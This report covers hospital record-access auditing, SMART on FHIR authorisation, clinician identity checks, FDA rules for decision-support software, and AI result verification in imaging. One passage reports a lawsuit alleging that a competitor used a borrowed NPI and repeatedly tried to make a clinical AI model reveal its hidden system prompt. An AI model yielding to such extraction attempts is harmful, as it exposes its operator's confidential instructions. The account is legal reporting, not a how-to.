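Hospital audit logs are too large to read by eye. In four months, 3,303 workers performed 2,840,249 logged actions on the records of 382 newborns studied by Li and colleagues, an average of more than 7,400 per baby. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan's hospitals collected over 4 million log records in one week. According to the paper, hospitals at the time usually investigated after a complaint or watched the records of famous patients such as Britney Spears, whose record hospital employees had improperly opened in 2008. Neither method does much to protect ordinary patients who don't suspect improper access.

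The simplest automatic search applies a fixed rule. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes Denmark's national system, which sends patients a letter if a family doctor or specialist who is not treating them opens their record. The system infers who is treating whom from hospital admissions, payments to family doctors and referrals to specialists. The letter is close to the notice Anderson wanted patients to receive, but it goes only to those with some cause for concern. Denmark also checks a random sample of the logs, and a small number of abuse cases come to light each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a court sentence.

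Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour. Oslo University Hospital finished a pilot of one such system in 2012. Its developers described 17 suspicious patterns of use, tested eight of them, and scored about 7.3 million record openings. About 150 openings, roughly one in 49,000, scored especially high, and heads of department followed up 29 of them, a manageable number. The figures don't measure how many improper openings scored low, but the pilot probably missed many, since 13.6% of surveyed staff at the same hospital had admitted to snooping at some point.

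Newer systems learn normal access patterns from the data. One type, the variational autoencoder, is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary activity, so rows of data that it reconstructs badly are treated as unusual. There is little evidence that such systems work in hospitals. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers have rarely tested these methods on real audit logs. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, for instance, used simulated logs. Simulated snooping follows the programmer's assumptions, which makes it easier to detect than snooping on a real ward. Detecting misuse by looking for unusual access is also difficult in principle, because unusual access is often proper (a rare disease brings in specialists from other departments)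 and improper access can look ordinary.

Fabbri and LeFevre took the opposite approach. They assumed that nearly every proper opening of a record has a reason, and that the reason has usually left a trace in the hospital's database. Their software looks for a chain of entries leading from the patient to the person who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, one link explains why he looked. If her appointment was with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave, the explanation takes two links. An appointment with a doctor who has no connection to Dr Dave would not explain his access. For Dr Rao, the chain would run from the woman to the emergency doctor, to the CT he ordered, and then to the radiologist on call.

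Each kind of chain is a template that can explain thousands of openings. The software searches for templates that explain many openings, and an administrator reviews them before use. The software also infers which people work together, because hospital databases often leave that out. On a Michigan log of more than 4.5 million openings, the method explained over 94%.

An access to a record can have an explanation and still be improper. A doctor may have an appointment with her neighbour on Tuesday but read his old psychiatric notes on Sunday out of curiosity. One of the paper's templates counts an access as explained if the same user had opened the record before, so after a snooper's first visit, all the later ones would count as explained. The unexplained accesses are also a problem. They make up 6 per cent of the 4.5 million rows, or 270,000, and most are probably innocent accesses whose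 reason nobody entered in the database.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that staff in a large hospital network open records 1,000,000 times a day, and that 100 of these openings are improper. A detector catches 99% of the improper ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It then raises 99 true alerts. But 1% of the 999,900 proper openings is 9,999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

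99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

If each alert took an investigator ten minutes, one day's alerts would take about 1,680 hours, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. The investigators would spend nearly all that time on colleagues who had done nothing wrong, and would soon expect each new alert to be false.

Catching more of the snoopers would barely help, since even perfect detection would add only one true alert a day. The false alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real. The Oslo pilot kept the number of alerts low by following up only the highest scores and ignoring everything below them.

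A hospital can also run the detector on fewer record openings. Suppose it first excludes every opening that an appointment or a referral explains, which leaves 60,000, including all 100 improper ones. The same detector now raises 99 true alerts and 599 false ones, so about one alert in seven is real. This assumes that no snooper has a link to the patient that would seem to explain the opening. That assumption would often be false when staff snoop on colleagues or their own patients.

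### An email to the people who were caught

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested one of the mildest responses to improper access, a warning email. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large American academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission. The centre randomly selected 219 of them to get an email the same night, saying that they had been identified as opening a record with no known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that punishment would not affect the comparison.

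| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat incidents | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The difference is very large for one automatic email. The last line of the table helps explain it, since in nearly all the repeats the employee reopened the same patient's record. These employees were mostly following somebody they were curious about, perhaps a relative or a colleague, and had no reason to think anyone had noticed unless they received the email.

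The trial took place at one centre, and one of the paper's three authors worked for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring. The paper describes the trial as "nonrandomized" but also says that the centre selected employees randomly. Its description of the statistics mentions Medicaid costs at non-profit hospitals, which are unrelated to the experiment and apparently left over from another article. An employee flagged in July also had much less time to offend again than one flagged in January. These problems seem unlikely to account for a gap between 2% and 40%, but the exact "95% effectiveness" reported deserves less confidence than the direction of the result. The trial also could not detect a warned employee who carried on under someone else's login.

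The email's success also depended on accurate flags. The centre later confirmed that all 444 people flagged had committed a breach. A hospital that sent the same message for every alert in the example above would wrongly accuse staff of privacy violations for 9,999 legitimate record openings a day, and they would quickly learn to delete it. Some might also start avoiding records they needed, as respondents in the Norwegian surveys did.

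### Strict limits, or open doors and a later check

Hospitals have drawn opposite conclusions about access control. Some favour giving clinicians access first and reviewing it afterwards. Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle, in *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, argue that every extra check before access makes it more likely that an authorised person will not get the data in time, because a password server is down or someone left a pass at home. They also think that no set of rules can foresee every circumstance in a hospital. Fabbri and LeFevre give the example of trainees, who may change departments as often as once a week and whose care of patients can suffer if their permissions are not updated in time.

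The system that Dekker and colleagues designed checks little more than the user's identity before granting access. When Alice becomes Dr David's patient, he logs that fact and her permission to show her record to other doctors. If an auditor asks months later why he opened her file, he must submit a formal proof, built from his log entries and the hospital's policy, that he was allowed to. Software helps him construct the proof, and a second, much simpler program verifies it. The paper does not specify which record accesses auditors should question, a choice that the base-rate problem makes hard.

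Those who favour strict limits reply that later checks mostly don't happen. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority reported that hospitals defended wide access by pointing to their logs but reviewed little beyond samples and requests from patients. Staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010. Later checks also cannot undo a disclosure, even if the hospital disciplines an employee for reading about a neighbour's abortion.

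Røstad held that a health record should grant access when in doubt, although most safety-critical systems refuse it. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), puts availability ahead of privacy in a crisis, but treats heavy use of exceptions as a sign of badly designed permissions and recommends fitting access to the course of each patient's care. The studies from Norway and Michigan support that approach, since the hospital's own data could explain most record openings. Software that can find the appointment after a doctor opens a record can often find it beforehand and grant access without an override, leaving few enough exceptions for somebody to read.

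Patients can help check who has opened their records. On the Norwegian health portal, a patient can see who viewed her data, when and for what reason, although the entry takes a week to appear, according to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*. She may recognise the name of her ex-husband's new wife, a connection no anomaly detector would check for. She is less likely to recognise Dr Rao, the radiologist who read her scan at 02:33, and might report the access as snooping if the log gave no reason for it.

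The danger of delay is a major consideration in this dispute, but the evidence for it is indirect. The 26.5% of Norwegian respondents who lacked access they needed were reporting an obstacle to their work. The survey did not record whether any patient was harmed, how long the delay lasted, or whether an override would have solved the problem in a few seconds. The harm from snooping is no better measured. In a 2008 survey by the Data Protection Authority, 17% of Norwegians had no trust that hospital staff and similar employees refrained from looking at personal data without good reason. Patients who feel that way may withhold information from their doctors, and an override cannot recover that information in an emergency.

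## 2013–2026: how an outside tool identifies its user

A hospital hires its clinicians, checks their licences and issues their logins, so it knows who they are even when it gives them the wrong permissions. A company that sells an AI tool over the internet hasn't done these checks. It can rely on the hospital's login, or it can check for itself who a user is and whether they are a clinician.

Tools that rely on the hospital's login commonly use SMART on FHIR. FHIR, a standard from the international standards body HL7, lets health software exchange records as small structured units called resources, such as a prescription or a blood test result. SMART, which its developers began building on FHIR in 2013, sets the rules for how an outside program gets permission to read or write those resources.

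### Opening a tool from inside the record

Suppose Dr Lind takes over the care of the woman with the head bleed in the morning and wants to know whether any of the patient's medicines could make the bleeding worse. The hospital has bought an outside AI tool that answers such questions. She clicks a button in the EHR, and the tool opens with the right patient loaded and no second login. HL7's *SMART App Launch* specifies the steps between the click and the tool opening.

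The process starts with registration, long before the user opens the tool. The tool's vendor registers two web addresses with the hospital's authorisation server, which grants or refuses access. One is where the tool starts, and the other is where it receives replies. The server then issues the tool an identifier. It sends replies only to registered addresses, so a program that merely claims to be the tool receives none. EHR vendors enforce this step. Oracle Health's *Authorization Framework*, for example, requires registration before a program can use any protected data.

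A tool that runs on the vendor's own server can prove its identity with a secret key. Tools that run entirely in a browser usually can't keep a key secret, because a user or an attacker could extract it. HL7 calls these tools "public" and does not let their security depend on a built-in secret.

When Dr Lind clicks the button, the EHR opens the tool's start address and passes the tool the address of the hospital's FHIR server and a launch handle. The handle is a code for this session that the tool can't interpret. The tool returns it later so that the EHR can match the request to a user and patient. The EHR vendor NextGen encrypts the user, session and patient identifiers into its handle, which expires after 300 seconds.

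The tool then requests permission from the authorisation server using OAuth 2.0, a general standard that lets a program act for a person without access to her password. The request includes the tool's identifier, the launch handle and a list of scopes, which specify the data requested and how the tool would use them. It also includes a random value that the server must repeat in its reply, so that the tool can match the reply to its own request.

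The server checks the request against the hospital's rules and may prompt Dr Lind to confirm it. If the server approves the request, it sends her browser back to the tool with an authorisation code, which usually expires within about a minute. The tool exchanges this code for an access token, a short-lived credential that lets it request data within the granted scopes. Since other software might intercept the code on its way through the browser, the tool must also prove that it made the original request. It included a scrambled version of a random secret in that request, and now it sends the secret itself.

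Along with the token, the server sends a list of the scopes it has granted, which may differ from those the tool requested. It normally also sends the token's lifetime in seconds and, in a launch like this one, the patient's identifier. The tool attaches the token to every request for data. Anyone who holds the token can use it, so a short lifetime limits the damage from a leak. When the token expires, the tool may use a refresh token to replace it. One type of refresh token works only while Dr Lind is online, and another still works after she has gone home.

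If the tool requests it, the server also supplies a statement of Dr Lind's identity, so the vendor never handles her password. However, HL7's specification leaves user authentication, session time-outs and audit logs to the hospital. The statement is therefore no more reliable than the hospital's login, and anyone using a workstation that Dr Lind has left unlocked would be identified as her.

A launch also sets which patient the tool shows. If Dr Lind then opens the next patient's record in the EHR, the tool may still show the woman's medicines, because SMART does not keep the tool and the EHR on the same patient. A separate HL7 standard, FHIRcast, does that. Without it, Dr Lind could apply an answer to the wrong patient even though every credential was valid.

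### One patient, forty patients or everyone

HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines scopes at three levels. A patient scope covers one patient, a user scope covers whatever the current user may access, and a system scope covers whatever the hospital has allowed the program to access with no user involved. If the hospital holds records on 500,000 patients and Dr Lind may open 40 of them today, a patient scope covers one of those patients, a user scope covers all 40, and a system scope could cover all 500,000 if the hospital allowed it. Each scope also specifies a type of resource and the permitted actions, with "rs" at the end meaning read and search.

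| Scope | Whose prescriptions the tool can read | A reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | The woman's | Answering Dr Lind's question about her |
| `user/MedicationRequest.rs` | Those of Dr Lind's 40 patients | Listing everyone in her care who takes a blood thinner |
| `system/MedicationRequest.rs` | Up to 500,000 patients', depending on the limits the hospital set for the tool | Checking for dangerous combinations overnight |

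A leaked token would expose one patient's prescriptions in the first row and possibly those of half a million patients in the last. The system scope also weakens the audit log, which identifies the program that read a record but no clinician. Some tools still need this scope, such as HL7's example of an alert program that monitors every laboratory result in a health system.

User scopes pass on the hospital's existing permissions, including any mistakes in them. SMART cannot specify which records Dr Lind should be able to open; it only lets the tool share the access she already has. This increases the risk in places like the Norwegian hospitals that gave staff very wide access, where a curious employee might have read a few records without needing to, but a program with the same employee's user scope could read every record open to that employee in an afternoon.

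A scope can also allow more than the app needs. An app that records blood pressure needs permission to create "observations", which also lets it add other kinds of observation. A wildcard scope covers every type of resource the server offers now or later, so a patient who agrees to share her record today might also be sharing genetic data that the hospital adds next year. Newer versions of SMART allow finer limits, such as laboratory results only, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires American servers that follow it to support some of these limits.

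Narrow access can also put patients at risk. When the hospital's permissions hide part of a record, the server may leave out those entries and still report that the search succeeded. Suppose the emergency department can't see the woman's psychiatric prescriptions, and she takes an antidepressant that raises the risk of bleeding. The tool would receive a list without the antidepressant and might report to Dr Lind that none of the medicines is a concern.

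### A valid token for the wrong patient

A patient scope limits access to one patient's data without identifying the patient. HL7 describes scopes as "all about what and not who", and the patient's identifier comes separately, alongside the token. The FHIR server therefore has to determine which patient each token covers and check every request against it.

Suppose the woman is patient 123, and the server receives her token with a request for patient 124's prescriptions. The token is genuine and unexpired, and its scope covers prescriptions, so the server will refuse the request only if it compares the two patient numbers. If the programmers left out that comparison, the server releases another patient's record. A stronger login would not prevent this authorisation failure, because the user was authenticated correctly.

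Josh Mandel, one of SMART's designers, wrote in the forum thread *Feb report on health app vulnerabilities* (2021) that a program may send many different queries and "it's the server's job" to ensure that the program receives only authorised data. HL7's US guide also requires servers to support token introspection, which lets a program check with the authorisation server what a token covers, but the FHIR server still has to act on that information.

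In *Playing with FHIR*, published in October 2021, the security researcher Alissa Knight described a systemic lack of basic protections in the FHIR interfaces of aggregators and intermediaries, companies that collect or pass on records from many hospitals and insurers. According to Healthcare IT News' *Playing with FHIR?*, she tested three interfaces in live use, which served 48 apps and other interfaces and held data from 25,000 providers and insurers. With one patient's login, she could reach 4 million patient and clinician records. She also found that 53% of the mobile apps she tested contained built-in keys or tokens, a practice that HL7's rule for public apps is meant to prevent.

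Clinicians' logins had the same weakness in separate, earlier tests. Knight reported in *Hacking 30 Mobile Health Apps and APIs* that every interface she tested let her clinician account view patients who were not assigned to it. Half the interfaces did not use tokens to authenticate requests.

The FHIR standard itself was not at fault. *Security Report published* (2021), a post in the FHIR developers' forum, called the failures "basic housekeeping stuff" and noted that none of the underlying EHR systems appeared in the October report, adding that this was not for lack of interest in them. A hospital's own server could therefore have made every comparison correctly while its patients' data leaked from a company that held a copy.

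Three interfaces are too few to show how common the fault was. The 4 million records could be accessed, but that does not mean anyone stole them. Knight's sponsor, Approov, also had a commercial interest, and its *U.S. Healthcare’s “Last Mile” is Open to Attack, New Study Finds* announced the results together with a security product for FHIR interfaces. This is a reason to be cautious about the word "systemic", but a weaker reason to doubt the individual findings, because whether an interface shows another patient's record is a matter of fact.

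### Copies for patients' own apps

More copies of records will soon leave American hospitals under a new HIPAA Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services announced on 16 November 2026. As Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains, a patient's right of access now expressly includes receiving electronic records through a personal health app, if the hospital can produce them in that form. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Organisations generally have another 180 days, until July, to comply.

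The rule separates apps that work mainly for the patient from products that act for a healthcare organisation. If the woman with the head bleed sends her record to an AI app she has chosen, the app acts for her, and HIPAA's security requirements generally do not apply to the record once the app has it. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the head of the department's Office for Civil Rights is "convinced" the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. Those benefits are plausible, but Knight's tests suggest that some of the companies receiving the records will protect them less well than the hospital did.

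Patients also have to prove who they are, often many times. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well Connected Health, described using more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease, and called for "one universal modern identity" that every organisation would accept. This would save families a lot of work, but it would also make a mistake in the identity check more serious, because an impostor who passed it could request records from every organisation.

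### A number that anyone can look up

Many AI tools for clinicians have no connection to a hospital. A doctor signs up for one on her phone, and the vendor has to decide whether to believe she is a doctor. In the United States, the easiest check is to ask for her National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that CMS assigns to healthcare providers.

CMS publishes National Provider Identifiers (NPIs) in a searchable registry with each clinician's name, specialty and practice address, because insurers and pharmacies need them. Anyone can therefore look up a clinician's NPI. If an applicant enters a number that matches the name she gives, the vendor learns only that such a clinician exists, not that the applicant is that clinician or that the clinician's licence is still valid. CMS does not vouch for licences when it issues an NPI.

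OpenEvidence (2025), a court complaint by the company behind a widely used question-answering tool, describes how the company gave clinicians access at the time. Members of the public could ask two questions a week, answered by a model trained on a smaller dataset. Registered healthcare providers had unlimited use of the company's most powerful model. To register, they gave their name, email address, profession, specialty and NPI, and accepted terms forbidding impersonation.

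OpenEvidence wrote that it required the number to ensure that registered users were "bona fide licensed healthcare providers". Its description of registration mentions no step to check that the number belongs to the person typing it, such as a photo ID or a message to the clinician's known workplace.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), revised in 2025, describe stronger methods and define three levels of identity proofing. They forbid verifying an identity by what the applicant knows, such as answers to personal questions, because other people can often find out the same facts. An NPI is even easier to find out, because anyone can look it up in a public registry.

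| Check | What it involves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NPI lookup | The number and name match the registry | Whether the applicant is that clinician |
| NIST level 1 | Evidence of identity, with details confirmed against reliable records | A capable impostor; whether she is a clinician |
| NIST level 2 | More evidence and stricter checks, for example comparing her face with her photo ID | Whether she is a clinician |
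| NIST level 3 | A session in person with trained staff, who also record a biometric | Whether she is a clinician |
| Hospital login through SMART | The hospital's own checks when it hired her and gave her access | Whether somebody else is using her session |

Identity proofing, even at NIST's highest level, establishes only who someone is. A vendor that wants to limit its tool to clinicians must also look up each user's licence. The American rules for prescribing controlled drugs electronically require both checks before a doctor can sign a prescription.

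How strictly a tool should check its users' identities depends on what an impostor could do with an account. If the tool only summarises published research, someone posing as a doctor gains little, and requiring real doctors to visit an office would be excessive. If the tool holds patients' records or sends prescriptions, an NPI lookup is too weak. A question-answering tool may come to need stronger checks when its vendor links it to patient records, but users who signed up with only an NPI keep their accounts unless the vendor checks them again.

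### Why the FDA cares who the user is

Vendors have a regulatory reason to keep a tool for clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a medical device. Under American law it must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
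2. It works with medical information, such as entries in a record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

A program that gives a doctor a list of suitable asthma drugs can meet all four criteria. If the same program gives the list to patients or their carers, it fails the third criterion and is a device. "Health professional" covers anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists.

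The third criterion depends on who the maker intends to use the software. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify that user, but none of the four criteria requires the maker to verify who is logging in. This weakens the policy, because the exemption is based on the assumption that users are trained to notice a bad recommendation. A patient who signs up with her doctor's NPI gets the same recommendation but lacks that training.

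Not every tool for professionals is exempt. The software that flagged the woman's bleed is a device because it analyses a scan. Dr Lind's medicines tool might also be one if the vendor intends it for urgent decisions. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

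The 2026 guidance relaxed the policy on software that recommends a single option. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because the software recommends only that option. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) called the changes to the third criterion perhaps the most significant but "a bit confusing", because the guidance still excludes software that gives a specific output or directive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulation. But a doctor who sees a single recommendation has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with, so it now matters more that the user is a doctor.

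### OpenEvidence v. Pathway: a borrowed identity

In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company with a competing tool, and one of Pathway's founders. It alleged that in September 2024 the founder, who lives in Canada, opened an account with the NPI of a real medical professional in Florida. It also alleged that in November he used the account to try repeatedly to make the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern its answers. OpenEvidence regards those instructions as a trade secret.

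OpenEvidence wrote that it discovered the activity through an analysis in December, more than two months after the alleged registration. It added that it could not be certain which other accounts Pathway might control. If the allegation is true, the Florida professional's name was attached to questions someone else asked.

Before the lawsuit, Pathway replied that the inputs were "benign" and made "in good faith, and without malice", as quoted in OpenEvidence's complaint. It compared them to ordinary testing of a competitor's product. In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case as speculation meant to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*.

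Doximity, an American company that runs a telehealth platform, then bought Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 but kept the right to bring the claims again, and planned to pursue them against Doximity. Doximity had asked the court to dismiss that case too, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition" (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*). The two companies have since settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. The claim about the borrowed NPI was never tested at trial.

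### Epic v. Health Gorilla: organisations that claimed to treat patients

Hospitals also send records to other organisations through national exchange networks. If the woman's family doctor wants her hospital records, the doctor's practice requests them through a network and states that the purpose is treatment. The hospital relies on the network, and on the company that connected the practice to it, to have checked that the practice is a real care provider with a real reason to ask, and has not checked this itself.

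On 13 January 2026 the EHR vendor Epic and four healthcare organisations sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to these networks, and several of its alleged clients. Epic's *Federal lawsuit targets companies that exploit confidential patient records for profit* (2026) alleges that Health Gorilla enabled companies to improperly obtain and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records. According to Healthcare Dive, the plaintiffs claim that such companies sometimes pose as care providers and then share the data with lawyers seeking class-action clients. They allege that one defendant, RavillaMed, retrieved far more records than it shared, and that the records it did share contained no evidence of treatment by a clinician.

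Health Gorilla denies the allegations and says it "has acted in good faith", in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic, health systems file lawsuit alleging HIE exploitation*. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the lawsuit "an attack on interoperability" and arguing that the parties should have used the dispute process in their existing contracts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. The newsletter Health API Guy reports that the RavillaMed defendants made the same procedural argument.

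The two sides also disagree about how much a company must find out about those it connects. Epic told HealthLeaders that Health Gorilla's motion relied on a "lack of actual knowledge" of wrongdoing. Epic argued that Health Gorilla was responsible for knowing why its clients were taking the records. Requiring only actual knowledge would reward a company for not asking, but a stricter rule would make it harder for small clinics to join the networks, so their patients' records would be missing in an emergency.

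GuardDog Telehealth, one of the defendants, admitted the central allegation against it in a court filing, conceding that it had falsely claimed to be providing treatment in order to get records, MedCity News (2026) reported. A judgment filed on 13 March permanently bars GuardDog from requesting or using records through Health Gorilla's connection to Carequality, one of the networks, and requires it to delete those it obtained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). The judgment does not affect the claims against the other defendants, so it is not evidence that Health Gorilla knew GuardDog's claim was false. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* listed the case as pending in June 2026.

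Epic competes with companies that want to use these records, so it is not neutral in controlling access to them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* describes a separate case in which Particle Health, another company that retrieves records through the networks, accuses Epic of driving away its customers. Epic denies this and argues that Particle let customers mislabel their requests and used a gateway that hid which organisation was asking. A Carequality committee found that some of Particle's clients had improperly requested records for purposes other than treatment, and ordered a corrective plan.

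Epic had also accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving over 100,000 records for financial gain. It dropped those claims in June 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records.

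## 2016–2026: platforms where experts review model outputs

Epic and OpenEvidence went to court over outsiders who allegedly misstated who they were or why they wanted access. A hospital can avoid part of that problem by running an imaging model on its own computers, next to the archive, for clinicians it already employs. The hospital still has to decide who may see a result before a professional has checked it, and it needs a reliable record of who checked it.

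### From the archive to the model and back

PACS-AI is an open-source platform for running imaging models inside a hospital. Six Canadian institutions have installed it, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026). The heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it on current patients, while the other four mainly use it to analyse old scans.

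The platform checks the PACS for new studies, usually every 60 seconds. It reads the descriptive data in each DICOM file, such as the type of scan, and applies the hospital's rules on which models may process the study. These rules can depend on the site, the care pathway and the patient's consent. Once the scanner has finished, the platform copies the study to a local server running Orthanc, an open-source DICOM archive, and starts the chosen models. The results return to the PACS as DICOM objects, which clinicians open in an ordinary image viewer. The scans and the models stay inside the hospital.

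Each model runs in a container, which packages the model with the software it depends on. The developers found that the same model could give different results under different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They now ship ten benchmark exams with each container so a hospital can confirm that its copy reproduces the original predictions. Ten exams will expose a faulty installation, but probably not an error that affects one patient in a thousand.

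In Montreal, three heart models generated 607 jobs between 6 June and 22 July 2026, and 92 of them failed because the study contained no images of the kind the model needed. The worklist shows a reason for each failure, so nobody has to guess whether a missing result means a normal scan. Under IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), a model that checks for a collapsed lung and finds none should store an explicit "absent" finding, which avoids the same ambiguity.

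The format of a result limits how a radiologist can review it. In a DICOM structured report, each finding can have its own identifier, so the radiologist could accept one measurement and reject another. The radiologist can only accept or reject a screenshot or PDF as a whole. If it contains three correct measurements and one wrong one, the radiologist must either approve the error or discard the correct measurements.

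IHE left screenshots out of its AI Results specification because they would undercut its aim of results that other software can use. Barnett (2025), in *Imaging Informatics*, likewise expects structured reports to play a critical role in imaging's adoption of AI. PACS-AI's own heart models still write their results back as pictures when a clinician chooses to save them. An IHE committee tracker shows that 13 vendors tested the specification between 2022 and 2025, but that it was still not final in early 2026.

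### What "verified" means in a DICOM report

A DICOM structured report has a flag that marks it as verified or unverified. The flag is older than the current generation of AI tools and already appears in *C.17 SR Document Modules*, from the 2013 edition of the standard. *C.17.2 SR Document General Module* (2026) contains the current definitions.

| Field | What it records | When the software must fill it in |
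|---|---|---|
| Verification flag | "Verified" or "unverified" | Always |
| Completion flag | Whether the content is partial or complete | Always; only a complete report can be verified |
| Verifying observer | Name, organisation, date and time | Whenever the report is verified |
| Observer's coded identifier | For example, a staff number | It may stay blank |
| Author | The person or device that created the content | Optional |
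| Predecessor documents | Earlier reports whose content this one reuses | Whenever it reuses any |
| Preliminary flag | Whether the report is preliminary or final | Optional |

The verifying observer is a person who has the authority to verify such reports and accepts responsibility for their content. A verified report must therefore name this person, but this part of the standard does not require it to name the software that wrote it. The coded identifier may be blank, so if a hospital employs two doctors called Rao, a valid report might not show which of them verified it.

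DICOM distinguishes verifying a report from attesting it, which means signing it without the legal authority to verify it. In one example in DICOM's *C.17.2.5 Verifying Observer, Author Observer and Participant Sequences* (2026), a computer-aided detection device writes a report, a technologist attests it and a physician verifies it. The person who verifies a report may also be its author, but not its attestor. A program may write a report but cannot verify it. IHE considered letting software act as verifying observer, for instance by comparing AI findings with the radiologist's written report, and concluded that only a human can take that role until DICOM changes.

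IHE's 2022 specification for AI results listed clinicians' confirmation as "Out of Scope (but really important)", but suggested the verification flag as one way to record it. The 2025 specification for assessing results uses this flag. When a clinician accepts every finding in a structured AI report, the software stores a new copy marked "verified" with the clinician's name, and the archive hides the unverified original. If a colleague later reassesses the findings, the colleague's name replaces the first clinician's on the current version. For a screenshot, the software doesn't create a verified copy. It records acceptance only in a separate status object, which a program that displays the picture might not read.

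The flag is an entry in a file, so its reliability depends on who may write to the archive. A badly configured program could store a report marked "verified" under Dr Rao's name, and the report would satisfy the format. DICOM defines what the entry means, and the hospital's login and permission checks have to make it true. (FHIR has its own labels for AI content in the rest of the patient's record.)

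Hospitals also have to decide who can see results that nobody has verified. A presentation by Kammerer (2025) contrasts two arrangements. In one, AI results go into the archive, where referring doctors may see them before anyone reviews them. In the other, referring doctors get the signed report together with AI results that a radiologist has signed off. IHE suggests a PACS could hide unassessed results from everyone outside the department that made the images, but it leaves the decision to each hospital.

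If the result were hidden, the emergency doctor would learn of the suspected bleed in the woman who fell only after Dr Rao had looked at the scan. Hiding results protects most patients from treatment based on a false alarm. But it could delay the woman's care by several minutes if Dr Rao is busy with another patient, and IHE acknowledges that one might argue for wider access in emergencies.

### What a model must pass before clinicians see it

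PACS-AI restricts the display of model outputs as well as access to patient data. A new model starts in silent mode, in which it processes real scans as they arrive but the clinicians treating those patients do not see its output. This lets staff see how the model performs on local scanners and patients before it can influence care. Moving a model to clinical display works like granting a permission that the hospital can withdraw. If the model's performance worsens for one group of patients, the platform returns it to silent mode for revalidation. If that does not solve the problem, the hospital goes back to an earlier version.

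No model can reach clinical display without a "model facts" label. The label states the intended use, the eligible patients, the known ways the model fails, its performance overall and by subgroup, and the date of its last revalidation. Requiring a label does not ensure that it is correct. When the developers audited their registry, they found one label that listed the wrong type of scan and several models with missing files. None of the affected models had reached clinical display.

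The platform logs the inputs, output, time and model version for every run, along with what the clinician did with the result. Investigators need the version because a cardiologist may have relied on a measurement that the updated model would no longer produce. The developers also apply seven governance practices at each site, which resulted from a privacy assessment under Québec law. Among other things, hospitals must authenticate users on their own infrastructure, log who accessed what and why, and treat alerts as a way to set priorities, "never verdicts".

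In one workflow, which the developers have only tested, a model writes a second report on a heart ultrasound. The platform stores it separately from the cardiologist's signed report and compares the two for disagreements that matter to the patient. Separate storage preserves evidence of what the cardiologist concluded herself, which would be lost in a shared draft. The comparison is most informative if she wrote her report before seeing the model's, because otherwise the two may agree only because she followed the model's.

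### Why approval is not accuracy

Clinicians can rate any output on the platform. In the 13 weeks ending on 3 August 2026, clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute gave 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the reports the models returned. Of those ratings, 498 (78.1%) were positive. The share of positive ratings, like the rate at which radiologists accept flags, does not measure accuracy.

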